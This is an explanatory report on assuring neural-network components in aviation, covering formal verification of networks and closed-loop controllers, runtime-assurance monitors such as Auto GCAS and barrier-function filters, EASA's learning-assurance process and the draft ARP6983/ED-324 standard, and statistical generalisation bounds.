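The robustness and monotonicity requirements apply only around individual points from a test data set. A proof around one point covers infinitely many nearby inputs but leaves gaps between test points, so engineers must still choose which points to sample. The ACAS Xu properties are stronger because they cover whole regions, such as every encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. Proofs over whole regions are practical for ACAS Xu because its networks have only five inputs.

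Two Boeing systems in the study by Kouvaros and colleagues show the difference that the number of inputs makes. One network took eight numbers describing two vehicles and predicted whether they would collide as an aircraft landed. The team's verifier settled every question about it in less than a second. The other network classified images with 195,075 input values. The team chose 20 images that it classified correctly and asked whether small changes to the pixels could alter the result:

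| Maximum change per value | Proved robust | Counterexample | No answer in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Verifiers have improved since then, but proofs still get harder as the permitted changes grow. Engineers can train a network to make proofs easier, though this lowers its accuracy. The 2026 competition included a pair of networks trained to withstand different changes in pixel brightness. The one trained for changes of 2/255 classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66%. For the one trained for changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

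### Verifying a controller together with the aircraft

A separate competition covers closed loops. Its verifiers mostly work forwards from a set of possible states. They bound the network's output over that set, then use the equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach next. They repeat this until the end of the chosen period. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that period.

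Each set has to be slightly too large, because the verifier must not leave out any state that the aircraft could reach. The excess feeds into the next step and can keep growing. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which CORA, one of four verifiers, was used to check whether a spacecraft would stay within a speed limit for 40 seconds as it approached another to dock. The simulated flights looked stable, but the calculated sets grew so large that the result was inconclusive. CORA did verify, over a five-second period, that a small quadrotor would climb to a target height and stay there.

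The way a network is trained can also shorten verification. CORA verified two controllers that steer a simulated robot around an obstacle. Verification took 412 seconds for the controller with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets of possible states instead of individual states.

A closed-loop proof is only as good as its model of the aircraft and of the people involved. The competition includes VerticalCAS, a simplified collision avoidance system inspired by an early version of ACAS X. In its test, the protected aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending, and must stay at least 100 feet from the other's altitude for the next ten seconds. The system's instructions leave the pilot some choice of how hard to accelerate. CORA's verdict depends on what the pilot chooses:

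| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot always chooses the middle value | Pilot always chooses the worst value |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Safe | Safe |
| 22.5 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 25.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 28.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

At 22.5 feet per second, a team that assumed an average pilot would obtain a valid proof of safety for a system that is unsafe with a different pilot. A more cautious team would let the pilot, wind and sensors vary within wide limits, but this makes the sets larger and an inconclusive result more likely.

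The aircraft models are also much simpler than real aircraft. The competition's "airplane" has a mass of 1 and gravity of 1, and it doesn't model lift or drag separately because the network sets the forces directly. Such examples are useful for comparing verifiers, but to support an approval, engineers would have to check the model against flight tests, as they do with simulators.

### What a proof leaves open

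Somebody must still decide what to prove, and a reasonable-looking property can be wrong. For Boeing's landing system, Kouvaros and colleagues took 50 situations in which the network had correctly predicted a collision and checked whether it would still predict one if all the inputs changed slightly. In five cases, changes of up to 1.5 could alter the prediction. These may not be errors. If the other vehicle is a little slower or further away, there may be no collision, and the property would be wrong to require the network to predict one.

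Choosing a property to prove is even harder for a network that processes camera images, because nobody can define the set of all images that show a runway. An autonomous aircraft also lacks requirements for emergencies nobody foresaw, and a verifier cannot supply them.

Verifiers are programs too, and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Engineers can catch a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is dangerous because it looks like a successful verification. To catch false proofs, the competition includes some problems with hidden counterexamples that are hard to find. In the long term, the organisers want every verifier to output a proof that another program can check, in which case authorities would need to trust only the checker.

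Finally, the proof may use different arithmetic from the aircraft. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while processors round. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and calculates 1,000 + 0.4 − 1,000. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000 and gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.4. Real processors keep many more digits, but the order still matters. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a requirement on one computer and satisfy it on another.

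Such differences are usually tiny, but they can matter when two options score almost the same. In ACAS Xu, rounding could then change an instruction to go left into one to go right. One remedy is to prove a slightly stricter requirement. If rounding can change the pitch correction by at most 0.001, a proof that the correction stays within 0.099 of zero without rounding guarantees that it stays within 0.1 with rounding. Some verifiers, including PyRAT, can account for rounding directly.

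Another remedy is to have the aircraft's software round the network's inputs as Bak and Tran did. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so engineers can test the network itself exhaustively by running it on every one, using the same type of processor the aircraft will use. This works for a network of any type or size, but only if there are few possible inputs. It may be feasible for a network that takes five numbers, but not for one that takes a camera image.

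## Can a simple monitor keep a complex controller safe?

Testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and proofs do not yet cover a large network flying a real aircraft. Engineers can instead assume that a complex controller will sometimes be wrong and add a simpler system that overrides it in time, an approach called runtime assurance. Aerospace America describes it as putting the uncertain component "in a box". The AIAA task force thinks it may make some autonomous aircraft possible to certify, because engineers would then have to prove the simpler system safe rather than the complex controller.

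### The parts of the box

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the basic design, which has four parts:

- The primary controller normally flies the aircraft. It may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot, and nobody has to verify it to the usual standard.
- The monitor checks the aircraft's state and the controller's commands against safety limits.
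- The backup controller always has a safe command ready, such as levelling the wings and climbing.
- The decision logic determines which command reaches the aircraft.

In the Simplex architecture, the decision logic switches control of the aircraft between the primary controller and the backup. Another design uses a filter, which changes an unsafe command only as much as needed to make it safe.

Engineers can write complete requirements for a simple monitor, trace its code to them and achieve full MC/DC. Runtime assurance therefore still uses linear verification, but on a much smaller system. Engineers can also retrain the primary controller without verifying the monitor again. But the extra parts add cost and can themselves fail, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job.

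The standards body ASTM International based F3269, the first standard for runtime assurance on uncrewed aircraft, on the Simplex architecture. Its design allows several backup functions, which can conflict, such as one that avoids the ground and another that keeps the aircraft out of a no-fly zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe one system that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may enter the no-fly zone to avoid the ground. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes longer to develop and costs more. The second edition of F3269 allows for filters as well as switches.

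According to Aerospace America, a monitor can show only that the aircraft can stay within specified safety bounds under stated assumptions, not that the primary controller is correct. A delivery drone could stay within those bounds and still take its parcel to the wrong town.

### The mathematics of a safety filter

A state can be unsafe even if it breaks no rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor must therefore act while a safe way out still exists.

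Suppose an aircraft is at height z above flat ground and descending at speed v, and a pull-up can accelerate it upwards at a. Stopping the descent takes a height of v²/(2a). At 100 metres per second, with 30 m/s² of upward acceleration, that is

100² ÷ (2 × 30) = 167 metres.

The height left over is

h = z − v²/(2a).

The safe set is every state where h ≥ 0. At 150 metres, h is −17, and the aircraft will hit the ground whatever anyone does.

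A Simplex monitor would let the controller do as it liked until h was nearly zero, then switch to a full pull-up. A filter starts earlier and acts more gently. It enforces the barrier condition

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition lets h shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero. With α = 0.5 per second, a reserve of 100 metres can fall to no less than 61 metres after one second and 37 metres after two. It never reaches zero.

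To apply the condition, the filter needs to know how a command affects h. Let u be the commanded upward acceleration. The height changes at a rate of −v and the descent speed at a rate of −u, so

dh/dt = −v + (v/a)u.

Putting this into the barrier condition and rearranging gives the smallest acceleration that the filter will accept:

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v).

The table shows the result for a descent at 100 metres per second.

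| Height (metres) | Reserve h (metres) | Least upward acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 333 | −20 |
| 367 | 200 | 0 |
| 300 | 133 | 10 |
| 200 | 33 | 25 |
| 167 | 0 | 30 |

At 500 metres, the controller may steepen the dive. At 300 metres, the filter passes on a command of 15 m/s² unchanged but raises a command of 5 m/s² to 10 m/s². As long as h is at least zero, the filter never requires more than the available 30 m/s², so some command always satisfies the requirement.

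A larger α makes the filter act later and more abruptly. At α = 2, it would let the aircraft descend at a steady speed to 217 metres instead of 367.

All this assumes that the aircraft responds immediately and exactly as predicted. If the response is delayed by half a second, the aircraft descends another 50 metres, which raises the height needed from 167 to 217 metres. If the pull-up delivers only 25 m/s² instead of 30, an aircraft that starts it at 167 metres hits the ground at about 41 metres per second. Engineers can allow for both by calculating h with the longest delay and weakest pull-up they expect. With a half-second delay and a pull-up of 25 m/s², h is 250 metres.

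A formula for h is easy to find here because only height and descent speed matter. A real aircraft can also bank, turn and stall, which makes a formula harder to find. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the present state and check that the path stays clear of danger. The path must end in a state where the aircraft can remain safe, such as hovering for a helicopter or circling for an aeroplane.

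A spacecraft near another can stay safe by entering an orbit that never comes too close. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a spacecraft whose backup controller always had a path to such an orbit. Over 2,400 seconds, the monitor kept the spacecraft at least half a kilometre from its target, although the primary controller was trying to bring it closer. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) uses the same division between an unverified controller and a trusted filter.

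### Auto GCAS

Runtime assurance already protects fighter pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

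Here the primary controller is the pilot. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, it uses GPS and a digital terrain database. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started, and starts the recovery if that path meets the terrain ahead plus a safety buffer. On the F-16, the recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. The pilot regains control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

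The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots can switch the system off, and one predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make them do so.

In 1995, researchers ran flight trials to find out which activations pilots would regard as unnecessary. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and began a hard recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS activates with less than 1.5 seconds remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation is not a nuisance.

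In the pull-up example, the aircraft descends 150 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the recovery must start between 317 and 167 metres. The filter with α = 0.5 starts correcting a steady descent at 367 metres, two seconds before the last moment to pull up. That is too early by the Auto GCAS standard, which would require α to be at least 0.67. But the standard may be too strict for a filter, because pilots may mind a gentle correction less than a sudden 5 g pull-up.

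Other rules also limit interference. Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and pilots can select smaller buffers for flying low.

The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, the first during a steep strafing attack. In an undated tally, AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. AFRL also estimates that 75% of F-16 deaths occur when a working aircraft flies into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these.

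The system has since spread to other aircraft. It entered service on the F-35 in 2019 and, according to Weber of AFRL, will eventually protect more than 3,200 of them. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy was about to fit it to the Super Hornet and the Growler. Israel's F-16s will also receive it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

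These rescues are good evidence that Auto GCAS is worth having, but weak evidence of how reliable it is. Even if it had never failed when a pilot needed it, eleven successes would only show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below about 24%.

### Does the arithmetic reach one in a billion?

Suppose the controller of an autonomous aircraft needs rescuing once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor fails once in 10,000 calls. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the aircraft is lost at a rate of

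10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour,

or once in 10 million hours. This is impressive for two fairly unreliable parts, but it is a hundred times worse than the civil ceiling of one in a billion for a catastrophic failure.

One way to close the gap is to improve the monitor until it fails only once in a million calls. To demonstrate this by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 million calls without a failure. At one call per 1,000 hours of ordinary flying, this would take 3 billion flight hours, as many as testing the whole aircraft directly. The monitor saves testing only because engineers can create dangerous situations on purpose, mostly in simulation, and because the monitor may be simple enough to prove that it works.

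Auto GCAS would not be nearly reliable enough for this role. If it failed in 2% of calls, as AFRL's estimate suggests, the same controller would lose an aircraft every 50,000 hours. A 98% success rate is excellent for pilots because they hardly ever need rescuing, but this controller often would.

By this calculation, engineers also have less freedom to change the controller than promised. If retraining makes the controller need the monitor to intervene once in 100 hours instead of once in 1,000, losses become ten times as frequent even though the monitor has not changed. The controller's quality would not affect losses only if the monitor never failed. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to some existing confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

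Unnecessary interventions also add risk. If the monitor triggers a needless pull-up once every 10,000 hours, and one in 10,000 of those causes a fatal accident, the fatal accident rate from these alone is 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the ceiling.

Shared sensors do the most damage to the calculation. Suppose one rescue in a hundred is necessary because the altitude reading is wrong, and the monitor uses the same reading. It will then miss all of those cases, and the loss rate becomes

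10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

The aircraft is now lost about once in 100,000 hours, and a better monitor would barely help. Meeting the ceiling would require shared faults to cause fewer than one rescue in a million.

The monitor and controller can share other parts too. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that a YFQ-42, a prototype uncrewed combat aircraft, crashed in April 2026 because of a fault in its newly designed autopilot. A monitor that checks only the planned route cannot protect against such a fault if its recovery commands go through the same autopilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs with a separate monitor and backup at each level, from basic stability up to the choice of mission.

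### Too cautious or too slow

The AIAA task force warns that a monitor can be so conservative that it stops an autonomous aircraft from doing its job. Every allowance for uncertainty makes the monitor more conservative. In the pull-up example, allowing for a slow response and a weak pull-up raised the minimum height from 167 to 250 metres. That increase matters little to an airliner in cruise but a lot to a drone that has to fly low. Mathematical methods that find a safe set in advance can also exclude many safe states.

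One remedy is to give the backup controller more than one manoeuvre. If an aircraft flying up a valley can only pull up, the monitor must intervene just before it is too late to pull up safely. If the aircraft can also turn left or right, the monitor can wait until just before it is too late for all three. A related system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine manoeuvres.

However, computing more manoeuvres takes longer. Aerospace America treats runtime assurance as limited by time and computation, since a planning decision may allow seconds for checking but a perception decision only milliseconds. If an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, a better prediction that reduces the buffer by 20 metres doesn't help if it takes an extra 0.3 seconds, because the aircraft descends 30 metres in that time.

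If engineers derive a formula for h beforehand, the monitor needs only a few multiplications in flight, far fewer than it would need to simulate the backup manoeuvre. Engineers can also combine the two methods by working out in advance a large region from which the aircraft is certainly safe, so that the monitor has to simulate only a short path into that region. Shorter predictions are more accurate, so the buffer can be smaller.

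### When there is nowhere safe to go

A monitor can keep an aircraft only as safe as the backup it switches to, and some phases of flight have no simple backup. Auto GCAS switches itself off for landing, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground, and leaves safety to the pilot. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) point out that present methods rely on automation handing control to a human to deal with safety problems. They list "never give up" among the challenges for systems that take over part of the crew's work.

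The AIAA task force notes that an uncrewed spacecraft in trouble may restart its systems, and an uncrewed aircraft may circle until its operators regain contact. But an aircraft that circles too long runs out of fuel, which is unacceptable with people aboard.

A more capable backup can finish the flight. When a twin turboprop lost cabin pressure, Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for light aircraft, engaged automatically and landed it near Denver. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) calls this the system's first use in a real emergency. The two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they let the system continue because of cloud, mountains and ice. In February 2026, the FAA certified Autoland for the HondaJet Elite II, the first twin-engine jet to have it.

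The Denver landing shows that an automatic backup can do more than a few seconds of recovery. But Autoland is much more complicated than a system that only performs a pull-up, and engineers have to verify all of it. Runtime assurance simplifies verification less as the backup has to handle more situations.

The monitor can also prevent the controller from entering a situation it cannot escape. Before allowing each command, the monitor checks that a safe path exists from the resulting state. If the backup controller cannot find a new safe path at the next step, the aircraft follows the last one found. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even a neural network can then propose the paths, because the monitor checks each one before the aircraft relies on it.

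This prevents the controller from flying the aircraft into a state with no safe way out, but an outside event can still remove every safe path at once. If an engine fails just after take-off and the aircraft cannot return to the runway, it has left the safe set, and the barrier condition offers no guidance. Engineers could program the controller to do as little damage as possible, but they would first have to define damage. The same missing requirement made it hard to choose between a wet field and a quiet road.

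### Faulty sensing and voting

All these methods assume that the monitor has accurate measurements. If its altitude reading is 300 metres when the aircraft is at 150, it can calculate that there is ample height to recover even though a crash is already inevitable. Wrong data can also make the rescue manoeuvre cause a crash. Hobbs and colleagues warn that after a navigation failure, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

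Auto GCAS checks its data sources and does not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed. This is sensible when a capable pilot is in the cockpit. On an autonomous aircraft, switching off the monitor would leave only the unverified controller flying the aircraft, so the monitor needs another data source or a backup that works without the failed source.

Conventional sensors cannot detect some dangers. GPS and a terrain database can locate a mountain, but not an unexpected vehicle on the runway. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, want to place as little trust as possible in learned components by surrounding them with simpler systems that act as guards. They accept that a guard often needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings, a problem that also affects monitors for runway cameras. They propose several layers, in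 which a guard that uses machine learning has its own guard, and the last layer is a conventional system. Each layer can help, but the last one still needs a way to detect the danger without machine learning.

The AIAA task force calls for more research into voting architectures, which combine learned components with redundant systems that analyse the data independently. It argues that designs that rely on a formal guarantee of each component's performance can be brittle when something unexpected happens. In a voting system, the other members can make up for one that fails.

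The benefit of majority voting depends on the systems making different mistakes. Suppose three systems each misjudge whether the runway is clear once in 1,000 approaches. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on the same approach about three times in a million. If all three also share a blind spot that appears once in 10,000 approaches, perhaps because engineers trained them on similar images, the majority will be wrong more than 30 times as often. Knight and Leveson found this problem with independently written programs. Three networks that use the same camera are therefore a poor choice. A camera, a radar and a laser scanner are more likely to fail under different conditions, though heavy rain could affect all three.

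Voting also works better for measurements than for decisions. If three systems estimate the aircraft's height as 98, 100 and 160 metres, taking the middle value discards the bad estimate. But suppose there is an obstacle ahead. One system proposes turning 20 degrees left, another proposes turning 20 degrees right, and a faulty third proposes no turn. Either turn would be safe, but the middle value is no turn, so the aircraft would hit the obstacle.

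## What does a development process for learned components look like?

A monitor cannot make up for a learned component that fails too often, so engineers still need evidence about the component itself. The industry trusts ordinary software largely because of its development process. Learning assurance applies the same idea to machine learning by adding development steps that give evidence about the data, the training and the trained model.

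EASA developed learning assurance in two projects with Daedalean, a company that builds neural networks for aircraft. EASA then described the steps in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which manufacturers can use until formal rules exist. The steps extend the V-model. The system's requirements still come first and its tests last, and parts without machine learning go through their own V at the same time. Learning assurance is therefore a longer form of linear verification.

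### The W-shaped process

EASA draws the process as two Vs side by side, which form a W. In the first V, engineers work down from requirements to data and training, then back up to verify the trained model. In the second, they convert the model to run on flight hardware and verify it again, both by itself and as part of the aircraft's systems.

| Step | Evidence it yields |
|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD | Reviewed requirements; a list of operating conditions with their ranges |
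| Data requirements | Written criteria for the data's accuracy, origin, labels, coverage and independence |
| Collection and labelling | Records of sources and processing; checks of the labels; three separate data sets |
| Training | The model's design and training settings; training curves; results on validation data |
| Verification of the trained model | Results on test data; tests against requirements; stability and robustness results |
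| Conversion to flight hardware | A record of each change to the model and its effect on behaviour |
| Verification again | Test results for the converted model and the system that contains it |
| Independent checks | A separate verification of the data and the learning |

A network that transcribes air traffic controllers' spoken instructions for pilots to read needs its own ODD. The aircraft may fly almost anywhere, but the network's ODD must be more detailed, and might list accents, speaking speeds, radio noise levels and microphone properties. EASA allows a component's ODD to be narrower than the whole system's operating conditions. For example, the aircraft may fly where some controllers speak French, while the network handles only English. The network must then detect that French is outside its ODD instead of transcribing it as plausible English.

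Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives for the ODD but does not prescribe how to meet them. They developed a procedure and tried it on a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks. The procedure produced a more detailed ODD than earlier attempts at the same task. The detail matters because engineers use the ODD to decide which data to collect and to check whether anything is missing.

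### Collecting and labelling the data

The data set must be complete, meaning that it covers all the conditions in the ODD, and representative, meaning that those conditions appear in the same proportions as in service. One way to check completeness is to divide the ODD into cells and count the examples in each. The transcriber has 160 cells, one for each combination of eight accents, five noise levels and four speaking speeds.

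The two requirements can conflict. If a combination occurs once in 100,000 instructions, a representative set of 50,000 recordings has a 61% chance of not containing it. Engineers can record extra examples of it, but the network's failure rate on the set then no longer estimates its failure rate in service, unless they weight the results as in importance sampling.

People then label each recording with a transcript. If they repeatedly mishear "eleven thousand" as "ten thousand", the network can learn the mistake, and tests with the same wrong labels will count its wrong answers as correct. EASA therefore wants manufacturers to verify the labels and to be able to trace the finished data set back through every processing step to its source.

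Finally, engineers divide the data into a training set to fit the weights, a validation set to compare versions of the model, and a test set to judge the version they choose. In safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to have no data points in common with the other two. Even then, the sets may not be independent. For example, a network that has learned a controller's voice from a recording in the training set will perform better on a different recording of the same controller in the test set.

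### Training and testing

Before training, engineers specify the model's design, the training algorithm and the performance they expect. They also confirm that the model will not keep learning in service, since EASA's 2024 paper does not cover adaptive models. They then train and compare versions until one performs well enough on the validation data. A model that is too simple misses real patterns. One that is too flexible may learn quirks of its training examples, so engineers check whether training on slightly different data produces a similar model.

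Engineers then evaluate the chosen model on the test set. They also check it against each requirement and test it with small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and in adverse conditions at the edges of the ODD.

After fixing ordinary software, engineers can repeat the test that failed, but repeating a test on a learned component can make the results misleading. If engineers change the model in response to its test results, they begin to fit it to the test set, and EASA warns that they may need a new test set. Suppose a team tests 20 versions on the same 10,000 recordings and keeps the one with the fewest errors. If every version is actually wrong 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the version the team keeps will typically appear to be wrong only about 0.8% of the time.

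### From the trained model to the aircraft

Engineers usually train a network on computers with much more memory and processing power than a flight computer has. To make the network fit, they may remove some of its weights or store them less precisely.

Even slight rounding of the weights can change a network's output. The three-neuron pitch correction has weights of 1,000, −2,000 and 1,000. Suppose the flight computer can store only 255 evenly spaced values from −2,000 to 2,000. It stores −2,000 exactly, but 1,000 lies halfway between two of these values and is rounded to about 1,008. The correction at 10,000 feet then changes from 0 to about 8.

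EASA therefore requires manufacturers to document such changes and assess their effects. Engineers then rerun the test set on the converted model. Reusing it is reasonable here because they are looking for differences from the trained model, not choosing between versions.

The process also includes independent verification of the data and the learning. Some gaps in the data become visible only after training, through the model's mistakes. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed a Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor stands on a tall, roughly cone-shaped structure. A team could easily have checked that those images covered every distance and lighting condition without thinking of traffic cones.

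### The draft joint standard

EASA's concept paper is guidance from only one authority. Manufacturers want a standard that both EASA and the FAA accept, as both do with DO-178C, so that they don't have to prove the same thing twice. The G-34/WG-114 committee, which also wrote the review of gaps in the existing standards, has been drafting one, ARP6983/ED-324.

*Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared existing standards and guidelines with the committee's draft objectives for learning assurance. Only three of those standards and guidelines covered more than half of the objectives.

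The draft standard is built around the "machine learning constituent", which engineers treat as a single unit for assurance. It consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For the transcriber, it would include the network and any filter that cleans up the sound beforehand. A constituent may contain several pieces of software and hardware, or be part of a single piece.

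The new process applies to this unit and fits between the existing ones. ARP4754B still governs the system above the constituent, while DO-178C and DO-254 still govern the software and hardware that implement it. In their August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE say that the draft "does not disturb" the established system-level standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can confirm that the implemented model behaves like the trained one only after they have integrated it, so this check has to happen above the level of individual software and hardware items.

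The draft's objectives cover requirements, data, model design, verification and implementation, and they become more demanding as the possible effects of a failure get worse. Its scope in August 2025 was narrow:

- It covered only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer.
- It covered only frozen models.
- It could not be used for a component that needed a level stricter than DAL C.
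- It left out information security and human factors.

The restriction to supervised learning matters for autonomy because engineers often train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns from the resulting rewards. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a second edition. EASA (2026) has already added it to a proposed new issue of its concept paper, on which it invited comments until August 2026.

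The standard is late. The first ballot, held by SAE International, ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments from August to mid-September. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. But its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and the next meeting on 7 December. Worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. As of early December 2026, manufacturers have drafts and EASA's guidance to work from, but no finished standard.

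### How many samples are enough?

EASA asks manufacturers to put a number on generalisation, which is how well a trained model performs on inputs it was not trained on. The generalisation gap is

G = |error in service − error measured during development|.

A generalisation bound is a statement that G is smaller than some tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

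The simplest bound comes from test data. Suppose engineers test a model on n inputs, drawn independently from the conditions it will meet in service. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured error rate is off by ε or more:

chance ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

n = ln(40)/(2ε²).

Engineers need about 1.84 million samples to estimate the error rate to within 0.1 percentage points. Estimating it ten times more precisely takes a hundred times as many samples, or about 184 million.

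This number is conservative because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate. If engineers know that the rate is close to 1%, about 38,000 samples give the same precision. If they only want to show that the rate is below 0.001, and the model makes no errors, 3,000 samples are enough by the zero-failure bound.

Collecting independent samples is harder than collecting enough samples. Suppose 100 controllers each record 18,400 instructions, for a total of 1.84 million. If the network is less accurate on one controller's accent, it may get thousands of that controller's recordings wrong. In the extreme case, it gets either all or none of each controller's recordings right, and the data are equivalent to only 100 independent samples. The estimate is then accurate to within 0.14 instead of 0.001.

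Another kind of bound uses the training data, so it does not need a separate test set. But a sufficiently flexible model can fit its training data without learning anything useful, so the bound has to allow for the model's complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs that models of a given design can sort into two classes in every possible way. If d is the VC dimension and n the number of training examples, EASA gives the bound as

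G < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n].

Suppose d is 13,000, the number of parameters in one ACAS Xu network, although a deep network's VC dimension can be larger than its number of parameters. With 1.84 million examples, this bound allows a gap of 0.20, so a model that was wrong on 1% of its training data could be wrong on 21% of inputs in service. To reduce the allowed gap to 0.001, engineers would need about 226 billion examples.

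EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too wide for large models unless they have an unreasonable amount of training data. For now it points to bounds from test data, although these require a large test set as well as the training set.

Like any average failure rate, both kinds of bound do not show where the errors occur, and they no longer apply if conditions in service differ from those in the data.

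### What MLEAP found

The French testing laboratory LNE, the software company Numalis and Airbus Protect studied the hardest parts of this process for EASA in a two-year project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). *MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues) summarises the results from May 2024. The team tried methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing controllers' instructions, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and replacing the ACAS Xu tables with networks.

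The team obtained precise generalisation bounds for moderately sized networks, but the bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. Some published measures that were supposed to indicate good generalisation had better values for models that generalised worse. The team also tried two ways of correcting the imbalance in the ACAS Xu data, where some situations are much more common than others, but neither clearly improved generalisation.

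The team identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and all required expert analysis. The methods gave useful information about tables and images, but not about recorded speech. For the transcriber, engineers could still count recordings by accent and noise level, but would need experts to judge whether those were the right things to count.

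The team could mostly prove robustness only around individual inputs, except where a model had few enough inputs to analyse as a whole. They recommend combining proofs with statistical tests and trials in realistic conditions.

The project also found that the usual measures of accuracy can be poor indicators of what an aircraft needs. Its target for the transcriber was a word error rate of 10%. At that rate, if errors were independent, the network would get a ten-word instruction completely right only 35% of the time. The word error rate also counts a harmless error in "please" the same as a potentially dangerous error in an altitude. Somebody has to turn the system's safety requirement into a suitable measure before training begins, and learning assurance cannot do this automatically.

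### Does a good process show good behaviour?

The main criticism of the draft standard comes from the FAA. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is concerned that the standard emphasises how people develop a model over how the deployed model behaves. The FAA expects manufacturers to set requirements, and provide evidence, for six characteristics:

- Precision: how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
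- Behaviour: what the model does both inside and outside its ODD.
- Expected error: a statistical estimate of its error on new inputs.
- Confidence: how good the model's output is, in statistical terms.
- Sensitivity: how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- Data completeness: whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The pitch correction shows why the FAA is concerned. Suppose a team follows every step of the W, and the requirement allows 0.5% of outputs to be wrong. Only about 0.2% of the network's outputs are wrong, so it can pass even if some tests hit the faulty band. The aircraft would still pitch wrongly at 5,010 feet, even though the team's records were in order.

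Defenders of learning assurance can reply that conventional software also relies on process evidence, even for the most critical functions. If that evidence is good enough there, it seems unfair to reject it for learned components.

The comparison with conventional software development is only partly right. There, reviewers check the code itself against the requirements, so much of the process evidence is also evidence about the product. With a learned component, they can review the data and the training program, but they cannot tell from reading the weights whether the component will behave as intended. DO-178C and its predecessors have been used for decades, while learning assurance has hardly been used. For a new method that an assessor knows nothing about, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 50% chance of success on the first project.

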